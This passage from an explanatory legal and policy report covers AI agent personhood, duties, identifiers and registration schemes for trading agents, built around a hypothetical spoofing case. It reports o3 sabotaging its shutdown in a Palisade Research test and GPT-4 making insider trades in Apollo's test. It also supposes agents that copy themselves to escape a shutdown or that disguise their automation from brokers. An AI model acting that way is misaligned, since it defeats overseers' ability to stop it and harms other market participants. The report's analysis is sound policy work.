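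Company law has already produced a shield of this kind. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. The owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance per cab. The court held that the companies' lack of money was not enough to make him personally liable. A professional trader could similarly divide one strategy among 50 AI agents with $1,000 each, and close any agent that attracted a lawsuit.

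Supporters usually reply that lawmakers could require capital, insurance or human oversight. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) acknowledges these safeguards but warns that they would require substantial changes to existing law. The paper also quotes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, who thought it would be hard to justify excusing someone from blame merely because they used a robot or relied on an AI system. Keeping the user liable addresses that concern and removes most of the user's protection from liability, but as the table shows, it also removes much of the reason for creating a new legal person.

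The objection about punishment is harder to answer. A court can shut an agent down, but Leibo and colleagues note that it might copy itself and return with new credentials, like a dishonest business that closes and reopens under another name. It is also unclear what counts as punishing a model that runs in millions of copies. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted did so more often when told that no other copy existed. This suggests that the threat of shutting down one copy may have less influence on some models when others exist, although resisting shutdown in a test is weak evidence that the threat would prevent a fraud.

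The case for personhood is strongest when no owner can be found. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not help once the sponsor was gone. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) wants to encourage such agents by giving them their own cryptocurrency wallets and letting them pledge their reputations as collateral. But a ruined reputation does not compensate anybody, and losing it may have little effect on an agent that can start again under a new name.

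Blycha and colleagues would rather keep ownerless agents out of the system. In their design, every obligation belongs to an existing legal person, and an agent that loses its owner also loses its authority to act once its credential expires. This seems the better default for trading. Maya's agent has an owner because the account is in her name, and if she died, the broker would deal with her estate.

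### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues take a middle position and would impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights or making them persons. An agent would become a "legal actor" if the law treated its actions as its own and required them to be lawful. The law already protects some beings that owe no duties, such as babies, so in principle it can also impose duties on entities that have no rights. Slave codes are an ugly precedent, since they imposed duties on people while denying them rights, and O'Keefe and colleagues reject them as a model.

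O'Keefe and colleagues would also require companies to build agents that refuse to break the law for their users. Critics say that an AI system is only a tool, and nobody blames a knife for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require that it do so. They are mainly concerned with highly capable agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, but the idea also suits trading agents. An agent that refused to place bids it planned to cancel would have prevented the problem in Maya's case.

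Building an agent that obeys the law is much harder than requiring one. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that modern AI systems are trained rather than programmed with fixed rules. An agent can also know the law and still break it, as GPT-4 did when it made insider trades in Apollo's test. A duty to obey would therefore require testing, and the penalties would have to fall on developers because the agent would have no money to pay a fine.

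Agents may not need actual legal duties, because a court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) argues that this comparison will fail as agents become less like people, for example when one agent copies itself and deals with hundreds of people at once. That may be right in the long run, but the comparison works well in Maya's case, because a human could have placed and cancelled the same orders.

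Giving the agent real duties could also make things worse for Maya. Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer and, as O'Keefe notes, an agent that breached its own duties would be one. If Maya's agent had a duty not to deceive other traders, a US court could make her pay the full $180 even if she had not been careless. English courts might still refuse, because in the UKJT's view the wrongdoer must be a legal person.

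Kolt (2026) observes in *Superintelligence and Law* that agents acting in the real world will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their formal status, and calls them "de facto" subjects of law. The term fits Maya's agent, but it doesn't establish whom her victims can sue.

### States that have ruled it out

At least four US states had laws against AI personhood by December 2026. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee passed a law in April 2026 excluding AI, software and machines from the word "person" in its state code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Its sponsors were responding partly to robots being appointed chief executives and chatbots running for office, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

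Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 for a similar ban in March 2026, but the bill had not become law when the session ended. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, hoped to bring back some of his AI proposals. He has said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that his bill would stop people from using AI to avoid accountability.

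In June 2026, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* listed bills on AI's legal status as pending in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington. Ohio's would prohibit AI from being declared a person and from owning assets (Miller, 2025, *Ohio bill would prohibit AI from being declared a person, owning assets*). Under that bill, an agent could not have its own fund.

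Some of these measures have little to do with AI. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, and it puts AI on the same list as weather and astronomical objects. An animal-rights group has challenged Utah's law, and the case was still pending in June. Tony Rost, who wrote the article in The Regulatory Review, objects that the laws settle the question permanently while research on AI minds continues. He suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. His concern is consciousness, but a legislature could give an agent a fund to pay victims without believing that it feels anything.

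A ban on AI personhood does not decide whether Maya, the developer or the victims should bear a loss. It also may not stop software from running a company. An A-corp with human owners is a company, and companies are already legal persons, so a Tennessee court could treat the A-corp as a person without recognising the AI that runs it as one. A ban would not necessarily prevent a legislature from imposing duties directly on AI agents, as O'Keefe and colleagues want, but the legislature would have to name AI agents expressly instead of relying on laws that apply to "persons".

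Pope Leo XIV raised a moral version of Maynard's objection on 30 October 2026, when he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. The warning applies most strongly to a rule that makes only the agent liable, because Maya could then leave it running and take no responsibility for its victims. A fund that pays first while she remains liable for the rest is easier to defend, though it might still encourage her to watch the agent less closely.

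## Would identifying and registering agents help find who answers?

A fund for victims is no use to someone who can't find out whose agent caused the loss. Michael Selig, chairman of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, raised this problem on 28 October 2026 with the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards on a holding of Ether, a cryptocurrency, and spends them on groceries. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), he asked whether developers should have to register, who is responsible for what an agent does, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades.

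At the first Frontier Forum, one of a series of public roundtables that the CFTC (2026) had announced in September, Selig pointed out that current rules assume regulators can identify each market participant and its role. He promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for feedback, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. In May he had said that the agency might write AI rules for exchanges and other firms it regulates, according to Corso (2026), *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*. By early December no proposal on private users' agents seems to have followed.

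Companies that sell identity checks for software call them "know your agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks make. The phrase covers three tools that do different jobs:

- An identifier travels with each thing the agent does, like a number plate, so that an investigator can trace the act back to somebody.
- A delegation credential proves what the user allowed the agent to do, like a signed power of attorney.
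- A register is a list that an agent or its developer must join before the agent may act, much as a driver must get a licence.

### Number plates for software

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, because two customers can run the same model while one buys index funds and the other manipulates a share's price. The ID would link to information about that instance, such as its safety certificates and whom to contact to shut it down. They think IDs are most worthwhile where AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people, as Maya's and Tom's agents do. Kolt also calls for more visibility in his own work on agency law.

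An ID that the agent typed into a message would be easy to fake, but a digital signature makes that much harder. The company running the agent uses a secret key to add a code to each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that company and that nobody has since altered the message. A broker that received a signed bid for 12,000 shares would know which company's agent had sent it and could store the session number with the order. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and others, adds a way to tie the agent to an accountable person or company, which is the link a court would care about most.

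Developers don't always want their agents to be recognisable, as Perplexity's dispute with Amazon showed. A broker that invites agents is in a better position because it can refuse any unsigned order. Identifiers will probably spread first among businesses that welcome agents, although other businesses have more trouble finding out who sent an agent.

### Signed permission

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, designed a delegation credential by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems behind the "log in with Google" buttons on many websites. Applied to Maya, it would use three tokens, or small signed files:

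1. A user token from the service she logs in with establishes who she is.
2. An agent token describes the agent and identifies it.
3. A delegation token refers to both of these, lists what the agent may do and carries her authorisation.

The broker's computer would check all three before accepting an order. South and colleagues would translate limits written in ordinary language into structured rules that a computer can enforce. Like Desai and Riedl, they would not rely on the model to follow an instruction.

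The payment industry has built something similar. In September 2025 Google and more than 60 other companies announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which relies on signed "mandates". If the user is present, they sign a cart mandate listing the exact goods and price. If the agent will buy while they are away, they sign an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The shop, the bank and the card network can later compare the purchase with what the user signed.

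Mandates work well for specific instructions, such as buying a pair of shoes for under $120 by Friday, but much less well for "make money". A signed mandate to "make money" would prove that Maya had authorised trading, but not show whether she wanted the 12,000-share bid. A $5,000 limit on each order would have been better, because the broker would have rejected the bid, which was worth $12,240. Similarly, separate permissions for answering messages and giving out his home address could have prevented Matt Robb's unexpected visitor.

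A credential that shows his agent's price limit would weaken Tom's bargaining position. If he authorises the agent to accept any offer above $200, a buyer who can read the credential will offer $201. Cryptographic methods can prove that a price falls within a limit without revealing the limit, but a marketplace would have to build this in. Otherwise, Tom would have to either reveal his limit or leave buyers unable to check that his agent is authorised to accept their offer.

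US standards work in this area is new. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical standards, launched an initiative on AI agents. That month it also asked for comments on how existing systems, such as OAuth, could identify agents and control what they may do. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies. The paper it published for comment was mainly about agents that organisations run on their own systems, where an IT department can issue and cancel credentials, but Maya has no IT department to do this for her agent.

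### India registers the algorithm

India has gone furthest with private investors. Its markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), set out a full scheme in February 2025 in SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). It uses all three tools at once, though it was designed for programs that follow fixed strategies:

- Every order that reaches a broker through its programming interface must carry an identifier from the exchange.
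- The exchange must approve each algorithm that a broker offers, and approve it again after any change.
- Companies that supply algorithms must get onto the exchange's approved list. SEBI does not regulate them directly.
- Access requires a two-step login and a key specific to the supplier and the client.
- The exchange can use a kill switch to stop all orders that carry a particular algorithm's ID.

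An investor who writes a program for personal use has to register it only if it places orders faster than a set threshold. The brokers' standards body set the threshold at 10 orders per second on each exchange, according to Finsec Law Advisors, an Indian law firm. The investor may share a registered program only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

At ten orders per second, an unregistered program could send 225,000 orders during the six and a quarter hours that India's main share market is open each day. Maya's agent needed only a handful, and Navinder Sarao's five large sell orders would also have fallen within the limit. The threshold makes sense for finding programs that could overload an exchange, but not for finding spoofers.

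Orders below the threshold still need a tag. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), from India's National Stock Exchange (NSE), gives a standard tag for customers who trade by algorithm through a broker's app or its direct interface. It consists of twelve 4s followed by a 0, 2 or 4. Many customers use the same digits, so the exchange can see from the tag that a program sent the order, but it has to ask the broker whose program it was. A customer who runs a program at home must use a fixed internet address, which gives the broker a second way to trace the orders.

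NSE also bans algorithms from placing market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. The ban could prevent some expensive accidents, but it wouldn't hinder spoofing, since spoofers don't want their orders to trade and so name a price.

#### Where would Maya's agent fit?

SEBI calls an algorithm a "white box" if the user can see and reproduce its logic, and a "black box" if not. An agent built on a large language model seems to be a black box. Maya doesn't know how it picks shares, and the same instruction might produce different trades tomorrow.

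The supplier of a black box must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the supplier must register it as a new algorithm. That is manageable for a firm selling three fixed strategies, but a developer that updates its model every few weeks would have to keep registering new algorithms. It is also hard to say what "the logic" of an agent is if the agent devises a new strategy each morning.

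Maya might argue that her agent counts as her own program, which would need no registration at the speed she trades. But SEBI wrote that exemption for "tech-savvy" investors who use programming knowledge, and she only typed two words. If the developer is the supplier instead, NSE says its algorithms have to run on the broker's servers. An outside assistant such as Claude, running on its developer's computers, would not qualify in that form. An agent inside the broker's own app would be more likely to qualify. India also requires all programming sessions to log out daily, so a user who wants an agent to trade every day has to log it in each time.

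#### Results so far

SEBI (2025) postponed the scheme's start from 1 August to 1 October 2025 and gave brokers who were not ready a timetable running into 2026, because most of them needed more time to change their systems. These brokers had to apply to register at least one strategy by the end of October and take part in a test session by 3 January 2026. Any broker that missed the deadlines could not accept new private customers for algorithmic trading through its interface from 5 January. The rules have applied to every broker since 1 April 2026.

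The tags have not driven private investors out of algorithmic trading. In October 2026, Bajaj Broking launched a platform where customers can choose exchange-registered strategies or build their own from technical indicators (Bajaj Broking, 2026). SEBI was then still finalising guidelines on responsible AI, according to *Sebi reviews short selling, SLB rules; plans AI sandbox, bond market-making* (Business Standard, 2026). Nobody seems to have published figures on whether the tags have helped catch manipulators, and eight months is a short time to judge.

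### Europe tags the algorithm, FINRA tests its designer

Since 2018, the EU's MiFID II has required orders created by algorithms to be flagged, so that an exchange can tell which algorithm created each one and who initiated the order. The exchange's records also contain a code for the client and cover orders that never traded.

However, these flags describe only what happens inside the investment firm. If Maya connects an outside agent, the broker can treat the decision to buy as hers, just as if she had tapped the screen herself. The broker's own software might then choose where to send the order, in which case an investigator would find that software flagged in the record, but not the agent that decided to buy.

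In the US, FINRA registers people instead of programs. Since January 2017, people at member firms have had to register as securities traders and pass an exam if they are primarily responsible for designing an algorithmic trading strategy, changing it significantly or supervising it day to day. FINRA wanted the people writing the code to know the market's rules, and registration also gives it identifiable people to discipline.

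The rule may well cover a Robinhood employee who designs how the company's own agent trades. It doesn't cover an engineer at a separate AI company who trains a general-purpose model, because that engineer doesn't work for a FINRA member. Extending the exam to such engineers would achieve little, because thousands of people contribute to a large model and probably none of them decided how it should bid for thinly traded shares.

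### How Regulation AT failed

The CFTC has tried to register automated traders. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation AT, which would have required some firms that traded futures by algorithm to register for the first time. The firms would also have had to test their programs and keep their source code available for the CFTC and the Justice Department to inspect without a subpoena.

The rule on source code did the most to defeat the proposal. A high-frequency trading firm's business depends on its code, and the firms doubted that a government agency could protect it from hackers and departing staff. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise. The commissioners would have to approve any request for code, and registration would apply only to firms averaging at least 20,000 contracts a day. One commissioner, Christopher Giancarlo, still opposed the rule on source code, and in January 2017 he took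 over as head of the agency. The CFTC formally withdrew Regulation AT in 2020 and replaced it with a few general principles for exchanges on preventing disruption.

Selig could avoid that fight, because source code would be nearly useless for a language-model agent. The model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody could find the 12,000-share bid in them. An investigator would learn far more from the user's instructions and the agent's log. These are sensitive because they may reveal a good deal about the user's life, though they contain little of value to a competitor.

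### Tracing the 12,000-share bid

Suppose another trader complains about Maya's bids and a US regulator wants to know who placed them. Most of the records it needs already exist. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks each share order from the broker to the exchange, including changes and cancellations.

| Step | Who has the record | What it reveals | What is missing |
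|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange to broker | Exchange and audit trail | Which firm sent the bid and when it cancelled | Very little |
| Broker to account | Broker | Maya's name and identity documents | Her name is not in the audit trail, so the regulator must ask the broker |
| Account to agent | Broker | That the bid came through an agent account, and probably the name of the connected product | Possibly the model version and proof that the name is genuine |
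| Agent to reason | Developer, or Maya if she runs the model herself | Her instruction and whatever the agent recorded about its plan | Any link to the order, and everything if someone has deleted it |

A regulator can therefore reach Maya quite easily without any new identifier. Tracing the order beyond her is harder, because her conversation with the agent is on another company's computers. The regulator would have to ask the developer to search her chats for something that matches an order placed at 10:42 one morning.

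An identifier that both companies stored would fix this. The broker would record the session number with the order, and the developer could use the same number to find the instruction. The instruction could help or hurt Maya, depending on what she had typed.

A unique ID for each model version would be even more useful. If a regulator could see that 600 accounts running the same version had all placed large bids and cancelled them after selling, it would know to contact the developer instead of the 600 customers. India's shared tag for small users can't do this because it groups unrelated programs together.

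### Privacy and cost

In February 2025, after years of complaints that the audit trail held too much about ordinary investors in one database, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to include the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers. A code still links each customer's orders, and the broker can supply the name. Agent identifiers could work the same way, with a number that outsiders couldn't trace unless the developer looked it up.

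Other traders should not see the tag. If they could tell which bids came from a popular agent, they could study how it trades and trade against it, as the Norwegian day traders did with Timber Hill's program. SEBI addressed a related danger by telling exchanges to protect private investors' strategies, for instance through encrypted submissions.

The cost depends mostly on who does the work. A developer can sign a million users' orders automatically for very little. Somebody running a free model at home would have to manage keys and perhaps pay for a fixed internet address. Approving every change to a strategy costs much more, and the burden would be heaviest for small companies. A sensible scheme would require a signature on every order but require prior approval only for products that a company sells to many people.

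### Who would slip through?

An agent can trade without a programming interface by opening the broker's website in Maya's browser and clicking the buttons, as Perplexity's assistant does in an online shop. The broker would then see her usual login from her usual computer. India's brokers must detect orders that come in faster than the threshold, but an agent that clicks once a minute looks like a person. Brokers could look for other signs of automation, though a determined user could probably disguise them.

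People who want to manipulate a market can also trade through somebody else's account, or open a new account after a broker closes their old one. A register of agents does not help much, because a user can relaunch a banned agent under a new name within minutes. Banning the person is more effective, and brokers already have to identify their customers.

Selig's refrigerator is harder to trace if it holds its Ether in its own digital wallet and trades without a broker. The public ledger would list every transaction by wallet address, which need not be linked to anyone's name. A register would be most useful here but also hardest to enforce, because there is no broker to turn away an unregistered agent. Regulators might have to wait until the money reaches a firm that checks identities, such as a crypto exchange or, in this case, the grocer's payment company.

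### A name is not a liability rule

An identifier can link an agent to a person, but a separate law determines whether that person is liable, just as a number plate leads the police to a car's owner but doesn't determine whether the owner pays for a crash. Even if the CFTC knew exactly which person, product and session had produced a false bid in futures, it would still have to prove that somebody intended to cancel the bid.

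India's scheme is more useful here because it assigns responsibility as well as tracing orders. When a company supplies algorithms through a broker's interface, SEBI treats the broker as the principal and the supplier as its legal agent. The broker must also handle every customer complaint about algorithmic trading. Zerodha, one of India's largest brokers, interprets the rules in its guide *A comprehensive overview of NSE's circular* as making brokers fully liable for all orders, including those from customers' own unregistered programs. According to NSE, customers keep the profits and bear the losses from programs they write themselves, while the broker is responsible for risk controls.

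A US rule on that model would answer one of Selig's questions and give brokers a strong reason to be selective about which agents they admit. Robinhood's terms instead put the risk of the agent's orders on the customer, so American brokers would probably fight such a rule.

None of these schemes helps the trader who lost $60 very much. Tags and audit trails are for exchanges and regulators, and he can't search them. In England he could ask a court to order the broker to identify its customer, under a rule the House of Lords laid down in *Norwich Pharmacal* (1974) for people who get mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing. But he would first need a good arguable case that somebody had wronged him, and his claim in negligence is weak. The application could easily cost him thousands of pounds in legal fees, and he probably couldn't sue the customer even if he learned her name.
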